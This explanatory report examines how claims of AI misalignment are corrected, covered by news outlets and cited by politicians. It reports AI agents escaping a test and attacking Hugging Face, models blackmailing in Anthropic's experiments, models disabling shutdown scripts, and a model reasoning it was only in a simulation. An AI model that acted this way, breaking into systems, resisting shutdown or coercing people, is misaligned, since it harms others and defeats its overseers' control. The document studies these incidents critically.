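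Hugging Face keeps its blog in a public repository, which records the date of each edit and the words removed and added. This is more precise than a note summarising a change, and it let Dubach identify the corrections one by one. He wrote that corrections like these were not a failure of public reporting, but that "changing the claims silently" would be. However, most readers of a news post do not think to check its edit log, so the log does not help them.

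On 25 November, four months after OpenAI's admission, Hugging Face's original notice still described the model behind the attack as "not known". This was accurate when Hugging Face wrote it, but the notice contained no update or link to the later findings. Someone who found the page through a search engine would think the attacker was still unidentified.

Links usually run only from the newer document to the older one. OpenAI's technical report links back to the July post, and METR's review links to both the July post and the Black Hat video. Anthropic's updates on blackmail also appeared as new publications. A follow-up can include new evidence and leaves the first account intact for comparison. But a reader who finds the first account can't tell from it that the second exists unless somebody adds a link. Company blogs have no equivalent of arXiv's permanent versions, so each company decides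 whether to mark a change.

A company can also revise its history without editing the original page. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" in how its new post about safety described the cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). For people who never look up the original announcement, a contested retelling like this has a similar effect to a silent edit.

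METR corrected a mistake before publishing and told readers about it. Its researchers at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned it was part of an agent's name. The mistake is minor, but admitting it gives readers some idea of how hard the evidence was to interpret.

### Promises and habits

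OpenAI made specific commitments during the Hugging Face incident and kept at least two. It promised a technical report on 24 July and published one 33 days later. It announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would describe the terms of their review, and they did. On 4 August it promised to keep posting updates on the original page, but three weeks later it published its main findings as separate documents. These promises covered only this incident and do not oblige the company to do the same next time.

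Other commitments are weaker. In August OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation, which METR had not been able to examine. It said the review would inform further improvements, but did not say it would publish the findings. OpenAI also introduced stricter rules for its staff, who are expected to pause an activity if they receive the most serious kind of alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule could stop an incident sooner, but it does not require anyone to tell the public about the incident.

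METR has a standing policy of refusing payment. At the start, OpenAI accepted the condition that METR could describe the scope and terms of the review. But the extra visits happened only because OpenAI chose to offer them, and without them METR would have had to rely on the smaller set of transcripts.

Dated updates, visible edit logs and links to earlier accounts look more like habits than rules. They worked fairly well in this case, where many reporters were asking questions and Hugging Face, the company harmed, could publish what it found in its own logs whether or not OpenAI agreed. When a model misbehaves only inside its developer's systems, nobody outside has such records, and the developer can leave its first account uncorrected without anyone noticing.

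According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a firmer approach, with independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Companies would log their agents' misbehaviour, and outsiders would investigate the worst cases or review the company's own investigation. With a log, investigators could at least identify incidents that had never had a public account. So far, no company is bound to follow the proposal.

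## How newsrooms correct and frame AI stories

People who read about a misalignment claim in the news will usually learn of a developer's later update only if a newsroom reports it. Newsrooms seldom follow up when a journal retracts research they have covered. In *Do journalists update retracted science news?*, Valinciute and Halffman (2025) examined news articles about COVID-19 papers that were later retracted and found updates on only 8% of the articles. Most of the updates were in elite or specialist outlets, and few explained in plain language how the retraction affected the original story.

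*We do the best we can with the information we have* (Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall, 2026) cites these results and also mentions a case in which newspapers did better. Of the largest American newspapers, 52% covered a study claiming that the drug MDMA damages certain brain cells in primates, and 54% of those newspapers also covered its retraction.

### Why journalists rarely look back

Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues interviewed ten journalists in the UK and ten in Finland to find out why updates are so rare. None had a routine for checking whether journals had retracted research they had covered. They usually learned of retractions by chance, from social media, colleagues or the Retraction Watch website. One, who cited hundreds of studies in stories every year, said that checking them all was "just not feasible now".

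Lack of time is another reason journalists don't return to cover retractions. In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), Iwaniec-Thompson said some reporters have as little as 15 minutes to verify a story. Journalists also have little incentive to look back, since nobody pays freelancers to recheck old articles. The interviewees thought the public found most retractions boring, and several disliked discrediting a theory they had once reported as fact.

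Finnish science journalists usually had time to check research before reporting it, and they are expected under their professional code to follow stories through. Yet follow-up stories were rare in Finland too. Extra time before publication doesn't help journalists follow up if they never hear that anything has changed.

Even journalists who investigate problems with research have to be selective. Fleerackers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 of them for *Holding Science to Account* and found that such stories often take several interviews and extensive work with documents, so whether anyone reports a story depends partly on how feasible it is.

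These obstacles are probably greater for AI stories. A reporter can look up a medical paper in the Retraction Watch database, but Google DeepMind's reanalysis of the shutdown experiments would not be there, because it appeared on a forum and led to no retraction.

Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues also analysed 73 online stories about 21 prominent retracted papers. All appeared after the retraction, so the sample doesn't measure how often outlets update old articles. Ten did not mention the retraction, and eight of those presented the paper as current research. Neutral reporting was the most common approach (20 stories), but 18 used sensational language and 13 expressed distrust of science. Only five presented the retraction as a good sign. Altmetric counts blogs as news, and blogs made up much of the sample, so these numbers are a poor guide to newspaper coverage.

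Many of the stories focused on fraud and paid little attention to failures of peer review. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Science Media Monitor No. 3 (update) on Retractions of Scientific Findings* (2019) found a similar pattern in coverage of three retractions, where the stories featured a deceptive researcher who had fooled editors and reviewers. If reporters need a culprit to make a correction interesting, many corrections of misalignment claims will have trouble getting attention, because ambiguous instructions are a less interesting explanation than fraud, and less interesting than the claim that a model wants to survive.

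### What the written rules require

The *Journalist's Guidelines* (2024) of Finland's Council for Mass Media require outlets to correct an essential factual error as soon as possible, in every channel where the story appeared, so that the correction will "reach the public as widely as possible". Outlets must explain the error and state how and when they fixed it. The correction's prominence must match the seriousness of the error, and if necessary the outlet must also publish a new story. Outlets must also disclose other changes that significantly alter a story's substance.

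An earlier version, *Guidelines for Journalists*, aimed corrections at "those who have had access to the incorrect information". Under the new wording, outlets should reach many people, but these may not be the people who read the error. The requirement to use the same channels partly makes up for this.

Finnish outlets have not always followed the guidelines on corrections. A thesis on online corrections, *"Juttua on korjattu" verkkojournalismin oikaisukäytännöt päivityksen tarpeessa*, examined 70 articles. In 26 cases the outlet broke the guidelines when it corrected the article, for example by changing the text without telling readers, and in 16 it made no correction.

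In the UK, the press regulator IPSO enforces a code that covers headlines. According to its *A question of accuracy*, newspapers must take care not to publish headlines that the text does not support, and must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and "with due prominence". The South African Press Council's *Guidance note on publication of apologies and corrections* (2021) is stricter in one respect, requiring online publications to correct minor factual errors too.

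More people see a headline than read the article, so an error in a headline may need a separate correction, sometimes on the top half of the homepage (IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* sets out the options). If the error was only in the text and the outlet has fixed it, a note at the end of the article may be enough.

An accurate article does not excuse a misleading headline. Tyrrell's *The hero or the villain* describes a case in which Mail Online's homepage gave a false impression of a security guard. The linked article made the guard's role clear, but IPSO still required a correction. By the same reasoning, a headline saying that an AI drone attacked its operator would need correcting even if the article explained that the event was hypothetical.

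Most of these rules apply only to errors, which limits their use for AI stories. An article from May 2025 that accurately reported Palisade's shutdown results did not become inaccurate when DeepMind proposed another explanation, so these rules would not clearly require an update. The Finnish guidelines have a separate rule that fits better, under which journalists who publish news based on limited information must add essential new information when it becomes available and should try to follow events to the end. Many later findings about misalignment claims are new information of this kind, because they change the explanation of a behaviour without showing that the first report was false.

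### What readers of old links and copies see

Someone who follows an old link may find a corrected article, an uncorrected one or nothing. The Associated Press, a news agency, overwrites the online version of a live story when it makes a correction. Its *Telling the Story* tells staff to label the change a correction and to avoid euphemisms such as "clarifies". Returning readers then see the corrected story, but may have to scroll to the bottom to learn that it changed.

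Reuters, another news agency, requires a line at the top of each corrected story explaining the correction. It reserves withdrawal for stories too flawed to correct. In 2011 it withdrew a column that wrongly stated that News Corp had received billions in tax refunds, and the old link led only to an error page (Poynter, 2011). Reuters then announced that it would put a note at the top of retracted articles and strike through the incorrect passages, according to iMediaEthics' *Reuters Changes Retraction Practices*. However, under an undated version of its handbook, staff are to withdraw such stories from websites and ask online customers to remove them, so some readers may still find an empty page.

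Some of the journalists Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues interviewed preferred unannounced edits to follow-up stories. Even readers who return to the story can't spot such an edit without an older copy. Outlets can also amend the text and leave the headline alone, as several did with the drone story.

An outlet can't correct a screenshot that people have already shared, so the best it can do is publish a correction where they are likely to have seen the original. IPSO generally requires outlets to correct a significant error in a social media post on the same platform, and usually from the same account. The Mail once argued that this would be disproportionate because it had already deleted the posts. IPSO first accepted the Mail's other corrections as sufficient, but changed its mind after a review, HoldtheFrontPage reported. Deleting a post keeps new readers from finding it there, but doesn't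 correct the error for people who have already seen it or who come across a screenshot.

News sites usually paste agency stories into their own systems, where the agency can't change them. Poynter (2018) counted 149 corrections by AP in one month and found that uncorrected versions of more than half the stories remained on other sites. The year before, AP had reported that a Ukrainian journalist was beaten to death, although he had survived. AP corrected the story six days later, but the false version stayed on the sites of several newspapers and broadcasters. The count does not measure how many people read the uncorrected copies.

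AP asks subscribers to publish its corrections, but they decide whether to do so. Subscribers can also write new headlines, as Fortune apparently did with AP's article about Moltbook, and correcting AP's text would not change those headlines.

### The AP guidance on humanlike language

A newsroom can avoid some corrections by choosing its words more carefully. On 23 September 2026 the AP Stylebook, a guide that many newsrooms follow, posted on X that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. AP also advised them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect.

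*AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) had already announced similar AP guidance against attributing human characteristics to AI or using gendered pronouns for it. The Stylebook edition published in May 2026 added an entry on "AI agent", a term for systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). AP therefore accepts that an AI system can act, even though it tells journalists not to write that the system wants anything.

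The September post annoyed several people who work for AI companies. Landymore (2026) collected their reactions with obvious amusement in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AI systems clearly do think, and that any definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes a system able to solve famous mathematical problems. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people often use mental words without meaning them literally.

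These critics work for companies that benefit when the public thinks AI is impressive, but that does not make their arguments wrong. The AP's practical advice doesn't depend on its accompanying claim about the nature of AI, which philosophers still dispute. Whether or not machines have minds, a reporter can leave out "wanted to survive" because the shutdown experiments did not establish it.

In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* answered a reader who asked what journalists should do instead. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, recommended asking experts to explain technical ideas and reading scholars critical of AI, including the linguist Emily Bender. Technical experts can help a reporter describe a system accurately. But critics of AI are only one side of this dispute, and a reporter covering an incident should also talk to someone who has examined the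 evidence.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and treating people, not systems, as the ones who act. They admit that the resulting phrases can be clunky and longer than the usual shorthand, which is a drawback in a headline.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Navaroli objected mainly to the phrase "going rogue", which many stories about the attack on Hugging Face had used. She compared OpenAI's agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after working out that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that child had escaped containment. In her view, journalists who describe AI in human terms help companies avoid responsibility for flaws in what they built.

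Weatherby's New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (2026) traces much of the panic about out-of-control AI to misleading language that began with AI researchers and spread to headlines and policy. Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary that takes into account the risk of humanizing AI* warns that such language can exaggerate threats.

The Hugging Face case is a good example for this side, because a headline about a rogue AI leaves out OpenAI's own decisions, such as running the tests without its monitors.

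In the remarks Landymore quotes, AP's critics object to the general rule and don't mention "rogue". The case for using that word rests on what the agents did. OpenAI itself came to call its models' actions misaligned, and at least one agent carried on after noting that it might lack authorisation. People call a trader or a police officer "rogue" for acting without authority, and they may still blame the employer for poor supervision. The word can describe an AI agent in the same way without implying that it is conscious.

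Avoiding the word can also mislead readers. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" attributes the attack to people, as Bender and Inie recommend, but it suggests that the company intended it, which would present misalignment as misuse. "Containment failure" describes the agents' escape but omits their subsequent attack on another company.

Navaroli's comparison has weaknesses too. She says the child has "a ton of motivation", which is close to saying the child wants something, and AP says AI systems do not want things. She also mentions no rule that the child broke, whereas OpenAI's agents knowingly looked for ways around their instructions.

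"Rogue" is therefore defensible for the Hugging Face attack, if it means only acting without authority. It poorly describes the blackmail experiments, because Anthropic designed the situation to produce misbehaviour, and Moltbook, because nobody knows how many posts the agents' owners requested. Reuters' *Standards & Values* offers a more useful test than a list of banned words. It warns against calling a modest rise in a share price a "surge", because the word should match what happened.

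Plain wording can satisfy most of both sides' concerns. "OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company without being told to" makes clear who owned the agents, what they did and that no one ordered it. The article can then explain which safeguards were missing. An experiment could test whether "rogue" makes readers blame companies less by showing people the same headline with and without the word and asking who was responsible.

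### What fact-checkers can settle

Fact-checkers such as BOOM and Full Fact have been most useful for checking whether something happened, as with the Facebook chatbots and the drone attack. Their methods would not settle why a model disabled a shutdown script, because researchers who agree on what happened still disagree about the cause. Rating any one explanation "true" or "false" would go beyond the evidence.

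A fact-check may also be distributed differently from the story it corrects. Unlike the agency's other news desks, Reuters Fact Check does not send its reports out through a wire service, so a newspaper that publishes agency stories would have to find the fact-check itself.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is for an outlet to correct its own error, as in the experiment with simulated Twitter feeds, though this slightly reduces trust in the outlet. There is less evidence for other remedies, and much of it concerns whether a correction persuades the people who see it, not how many people see it. Stylianos Serghiou, who led the study of attention to retracted articles, told The Journalist's Resource that journalists should report retractions but the best way to do so was unclear.

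| Remedy | Evidence or support |
|---|---|
| The outlet retracts its own story | Tested in an experiment, with more accurate beliefs as a result |
| The correction shows the false headline with the true one | Tested in an experiment, and beliefs stayed corrected longer |
| A prominent notice on the homepage or article | IPSO can require it, and based its guidance on rulings and advice from editors |
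| A message to people who read the original | Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues recommend that journals do this, but did not test it |
| A follow-up story | The Finnish guidelines call for one if necessary, and Iwaniec-Thompson and colleagues recommend it without a test |
| An automatic notice on syndicated copies | Poynter proposed it in 2018 as a snippet of code that checks for corrections |

Researchers have also begun to study warnings on social media. In *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles on social media*, Yaqub, Kay and Goldwater (2023) explored a modified interface that helps people recognise news based on retracted research. Such a warning needs a record of retracted papers.

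Several interviewees most wanted an automatic alert when a journal retracts a paper they have covered or publishes an expression of concern about it. One had already received something similar, an email from a journal platform about a retracted article they had read while signed in. Such alerts could help medical reporters a great deal, but they also require a formal notice, so they would miss most corrections of misalignment claims, which come without one.

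A note on the old article is more practical for AI stories. A reporter who covers a reanalysis can usually find the outlet's first story about the claim in a few minutes and add the date, a sentence on what changed and a link to the new article. The note would reach people who find the old story through a search engine or a shared link, but not those who read it when it was new and never return to it, so an important change also needs its own story.

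## What the public and policymakers came to believe

In September and October 2026, pollsters found that most Americans were worried about what AI might do. They asked about AI in general, so the polls can't show how much of the worry came from a particular story or whether people had seen a correction. Official records are better for tracing particular claims because they preserve the words politicians used when repeating them.

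### Fear of AI in the polls

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. These 73% did not necessarily expect an AI system to turn on people. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse) and 33% chose autonomous agents doing the harm (misalignment).

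CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) included a question closer to misalignment, and most Americans surveyed in September said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone can easily call human control important without thinking that people are losing it. A truck driver whom the reporters interviewed said his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

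None of these questions mentions the shutdown tests, the blackmail tests or the drone story, or asks whether people had heard a correction. All three polls came out after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the fear they recorded may have come more from a real event than from earlier, weaker claims.

In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from a poll it had published in March. It found that 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier poll. If a real attack by AI agents barely affected this answer, a disputed laboratory result probably had little effect either. But respondents may have been thinking about jobs or misinformation, so a repeated question about losing control of AI would be a better test.

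### What risk stories do to opinion

Experiments can show whether a story changes opinion, because researchers choose at random who reads it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity makes people neglect the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities.

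The complaint turned out to be wrong, at least for individuals. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without reducing concern about current harms. People still prioritised problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

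The review adds that institutions may behave differently from individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its hearings on rogue AI has less time to examine biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi found that frightening stories about AI raise people's concern about catastrophe, which is relevant to the attention gap. It is less clear how long the effect lasts outside an experiment. They also studied broad narratives about AI's dangers, whereas a misalignment claim is about what a particular system did, and someone can later correct it.

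Researchers could measure the effect of a correction by showing one group a misalignment claim, a second group the claim and its correction, and a third group neither. They would then ask everyone what happened in the story and how much they worry about AI in general. Research on belief correction suggests that the second group would mostly stop believing the false details. Their general worry might fall much less, since correcting one story doesn't address their other reasons for worry.

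Worry also doesn't always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that would do so. If they are right, a story about a scheming AI may be memorable but do less to mobilise people than one about job losses.

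### When the number of incidents rises

Figures on how often AI systems misbehave can also shape opinion. Reported incidents may increase because the systems behave worse, because more people use them or because more people are watching for trouble. *Scheming in the wild*, the catalogue from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found an almost fivefold rise in reported incidents in a few months and examined how much of it was due to increased attention.

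The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat, and found 3.4 million. An AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving about 183,000. A second model scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on how strong their evidence of scheming was, and 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

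They then compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two kinds of talk about AI.

| Posts on X | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reactions to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Possible reports of scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents with clear evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If incidents had grown only as fast as possible reports of scheming, there would have been about 111 in the last month, not 319. More talk therefore explains only a small part of the rise. Attention can also lead hundreds of people to post about one famous case, so the researchers merged duplicates and checked 14 viral incidents by hand to make sure that each counted once.

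But attention can also change what people post. The story of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer broke on 12 February, early in the final month. Someone who had read it and then saw their own agent ignore a command had a new reason to take a screenshot and call the behaviour scheming. The proportion of posts with good evidence would then rise even if agents behaved as before. The researchers acknowledge that the increase could reflect "more attention and reporting on high-quality evidence".

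Wider use is another possible cause. Several of the incidents involve OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents, which people were trying in large numbers by February. A thousand agents will produce more incidents than a hundred equally reliable ones. To find out whether agents were becoming less reliable, the researchers would need to divide incidents by the number of tasks agents performed, and posts on X don't provide that number.

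Most of the incidents were also minor or uncertain. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, which meant that scheming seemed more likely than a mundane explanation but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report's credibility was in some doubt. None scored 9, and only the matplotlib case scored 8. The agent's owner in that case later published its system prompt, which didn't explicitly call for an attack. That makes misalignment a more likely explanation than misuse, though the owner may have given the agent other instructions.

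The catalogue is good evidence that some behaviours seen in laboratories also occur in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence that agents became five times worse in four months, though a hurried reader might take the headline figure to mean that.

### The blackmail test in Congress

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise, the source of the best-known misalignment claim, was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, March 2026). A story designed to be memorable is also easy to repeat without its caveats. That aim does not make the result false, and Anthropic published its method and most of the limits, but it is a reason to remember that the researchers had revised the scenario until models misbehaved often.

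The result reached Congress about a month after Anthropic first reported it. On 25 June 2025, a House committee on China held a hearing on competition in AI. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army", according to an account quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the committee in written testimony that the company in the test was fictional, that the situation was "extreme" and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in the real world (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He added that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly. But the rates varied widely, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody in the two main versions of the test, though it did leak documents.

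Clark used the experiment to argue for more government testing of AI models. He also wrote that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The experiment gives little reason to single out Chinese models, since Anthropic tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and both blackmailed less often than its own Claude Opus 4. Clark's better argument was that American companies were publishing such findings, and he doubted that Chinese companies would.

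At the hearing, Representative Neal Dunn asked Clark whether he should be worried. Dunn stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment, but he seems to have merged two different experiments (U.S. Congress, 2025). He cited Clark's newsletter on a model that tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". That description fits Palisade's shutdown test of OpenAI's models, which the newsletter had covered, better than the blackmail test, in which nobody told Claude to allow its replacement. Dunn was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude.

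Clark told Dunn not to worry, because companies were doing this research and publishing it. He did not distinguish between the two experiments or repeat that the company was fictional. A member who only heard the exchange would have learned less than one who read the written testimony.

### How the caveats wore away in the House of Lords

The same claim came up twice in Britain's House of Lords in January 2026. Before the first debate, on 8 January, House of Lords Library staff wrote in a briefing that models had resorted to blackmail when researchers stress-tested them in a "hypothetical corporate environment". They also reported that experts agreed current AI systems could not undermine human control, and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on the risk of "hype and scaremongering".

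In the debate, Lord Goldsmith called the test "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said that it was an experiment but did not say that the engineer and the company were invented.

Three weeks later, the claim lost more of its context when the Bishop of Hereford told the House that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened their programmers with blackmail. The bishop called the AI experimental, rather than the situation, and Claude Opus 4 was an ordinary commercial model rather than a superintelligence. About 20 minutes later, Lord Markham referred back to examples "where AI has taken to blackmail" without mentioning the experiment (Hansard, 2026).

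| Occasion | Who described the blackmail | Presented as a test? | Presented as fictional? | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing, written testimony | Jack Clark | Yes | Yes | Government testing and export controls |
| House hearing, spoken | Neal Dunn | Yes | No | To know whether to worry |
| Briefing for the Lords | Library staff | Yes | Yes | To inform members |
| Lords, 8 January | Lord Goldsmith | Yes | No | A ban on superintelligence until people can control it |
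| Lords, 29 January | Bishop of Hereford | Unclear | No | An international moratorium |
| Lords, 29 January | Lord Markham | No | No | No one-sided moratorium |

Speakers in the second debate had four minutes each, which left little time to explain the experimental design but enough to say that the blackmail happened in a fictional test. None of the speakers could have given Anthropic's fuller explanation of the blackmail, which the company did not publish until May, but the information missing from these debates had accompanied the claim from the start.

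The shutdown experiments are a different case, because Google DeepMind's reanalysis had been public for five months. In both debates, on 8 and 29 January, Lord Clement-Jones cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the view that AI systems had put their own preservation above human safety, though he connected this with experiments only in the first. He may not have had Palisade's test in mind, but either way the Lords did not hear that some researchers had a less alarming explanation for such behaviour.

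Baroness Neville-Jones said on 29 January that an AI program had "escaped autonomously on to the internet", but she did not identify the program or say when this happened, so her claim was too vague for anyone to correct. Six months later, OpenAI admitted to a clear case of roughly what she had described.

Nobody in either debate mentioned the drone story. The ministers who replied neither repeated the blackmail claim nor corrected the descriptions of it. That was a missed opportunity on 8 January, when the Library had already supplied more careful wording. Lord Leong came closest to a general caution when he said that MI5's warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios".

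Several members had help from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Lord Fairfax, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked the group, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. Similar arguments from different speakers may therefore have come from the same source. None of the three speakers who raised blackmail credited ControlAI, so it is unclear where they got the example.

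Other politicians have been less receptive to warnings about AI. In the United States, President Donald Trump and his top aides have largely dismissed the idea that AI could have harmful consequences, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That is a view of AI in general, and it doesn't show that they examined the shutdown or blackmail results and found them weak, which would have been more useful scepticism.

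### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress could cite a real incident instead of a laboratory test. Within two days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

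The bill applies to a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu said the model in the July attack had "gone rogue", but the bill's definition would cover an agent that attacked a company whether it did so because of its training or because someone had secured its sandbox badly.

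Another article on the site of Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists events that would trigger the government's powers, including at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and an attempt by a model to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order. The last resembles Palisade's test more than the Hugging Face attack, where the main problem was agents breaking into other computers. But the worry is far older than Palisade's test. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the Lords that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control. The bill's wording is therefore weak evidence that the shutdown experiments influenced it.

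On 6 August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, published by his office, that advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. By then Anthropic had also disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Rep. Lori Trahan called for hearings after that disclosure, saying "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive.

Some of the letters that followed were more careful with evidence than the speeches in the Lords. House members wrote to Anthropic about the three break-ins, and their first letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, named the models involved and the outside evaluator whose systems they had used. A follow-up letter from the same office quoted Anthropic's finding that one model had recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in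 a simulation".

The members included that detail and took it to show that a model can reason its way out of a correct conclusion. It could also have excused the model, since an agent that thinks it is in an exercise has not knowingly attacked anyone. They also pointed out that Anthropic had missed the earliest break-in for about three months and began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Congress has had less success getting evidence that companies did not volunteer. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that lawmakers sent OpenAI 23 questions and received a partial answer without the agents' logs. Representative Greg Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies with the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

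### Rogue agents or a negligent company

A Senate inquiry began two weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the attack. Senator Josh Hawley wrote in a letter of 9 September that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). The timing suggests that the later findings, several of which made the incident look worse, reached at least one senator's office.

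Hawley blamed both the technology and the people in charge of it. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. His subcommittee's hearing on 30 September was titled "Rogue AI", but he used it to argue that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his summary, "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

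The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to stop the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. On the same day, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

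Some critics think investigators are already using the wrong language. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that an inquiry into why a model misbehaved may end up giving the company a defence. They prefer to treat the incident as a series of ordinary safety failures over 64 days, starting with the warning signs of 26 May and continuing after the attack. OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after confirming that they were involved, and found one version still running on 29 July.

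The late shutdown strongly supports their view, because no theory about a model's motives explains why a company leaves it running. But they go too far in treating questions about the model's behaviour as a distraction. To judge whether OpenAI was negligent, an investigator will need to ask whether its training made such an attack more likely and whether staff could have foreseen it.

The record so far also gives limited support to their fear that the word "rogue" protects OpenAI from blame. Hawley used the word and still went after the company. The inquiries that Nguyen and colleagues list include ones by the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana, whose announcements refer to a data breach, a familiar problem for which companies already face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission and officials in California and Florida are also pursuing the matter.

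### How much the stories explain

To show that an uncorrected claim changed someone's beliefs, a researcher would need to know that the person had heard it, had missed the correction and would otherwise have believed something different. The polls don't establish any of this. The official records show that particular politicians had heard a claim, but not that it changed their minds.

The speakers in the Lords cited many other reasons for concern, including warnings from Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, the speech by the head of MI5 and a report from the AI Security Institute. Baroness Foster mentioned a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in which, she said, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks. Lord Goldsmith's argument for a ban would have been almost the same without his sentence about blackmail. Lord Markham accepted the blackmail story in its least accurate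 form and still opposed a one-sided moratorium, because he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop superintelligence first.

American politicians were also worried before the July attack. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members at a House roundtable in April moved from discussing chatbots and sensitive government data to fears of destruction. One member feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. This is nearly the reverse of the drone story, in which a human refused permission for a strike the AI tried to carry out.

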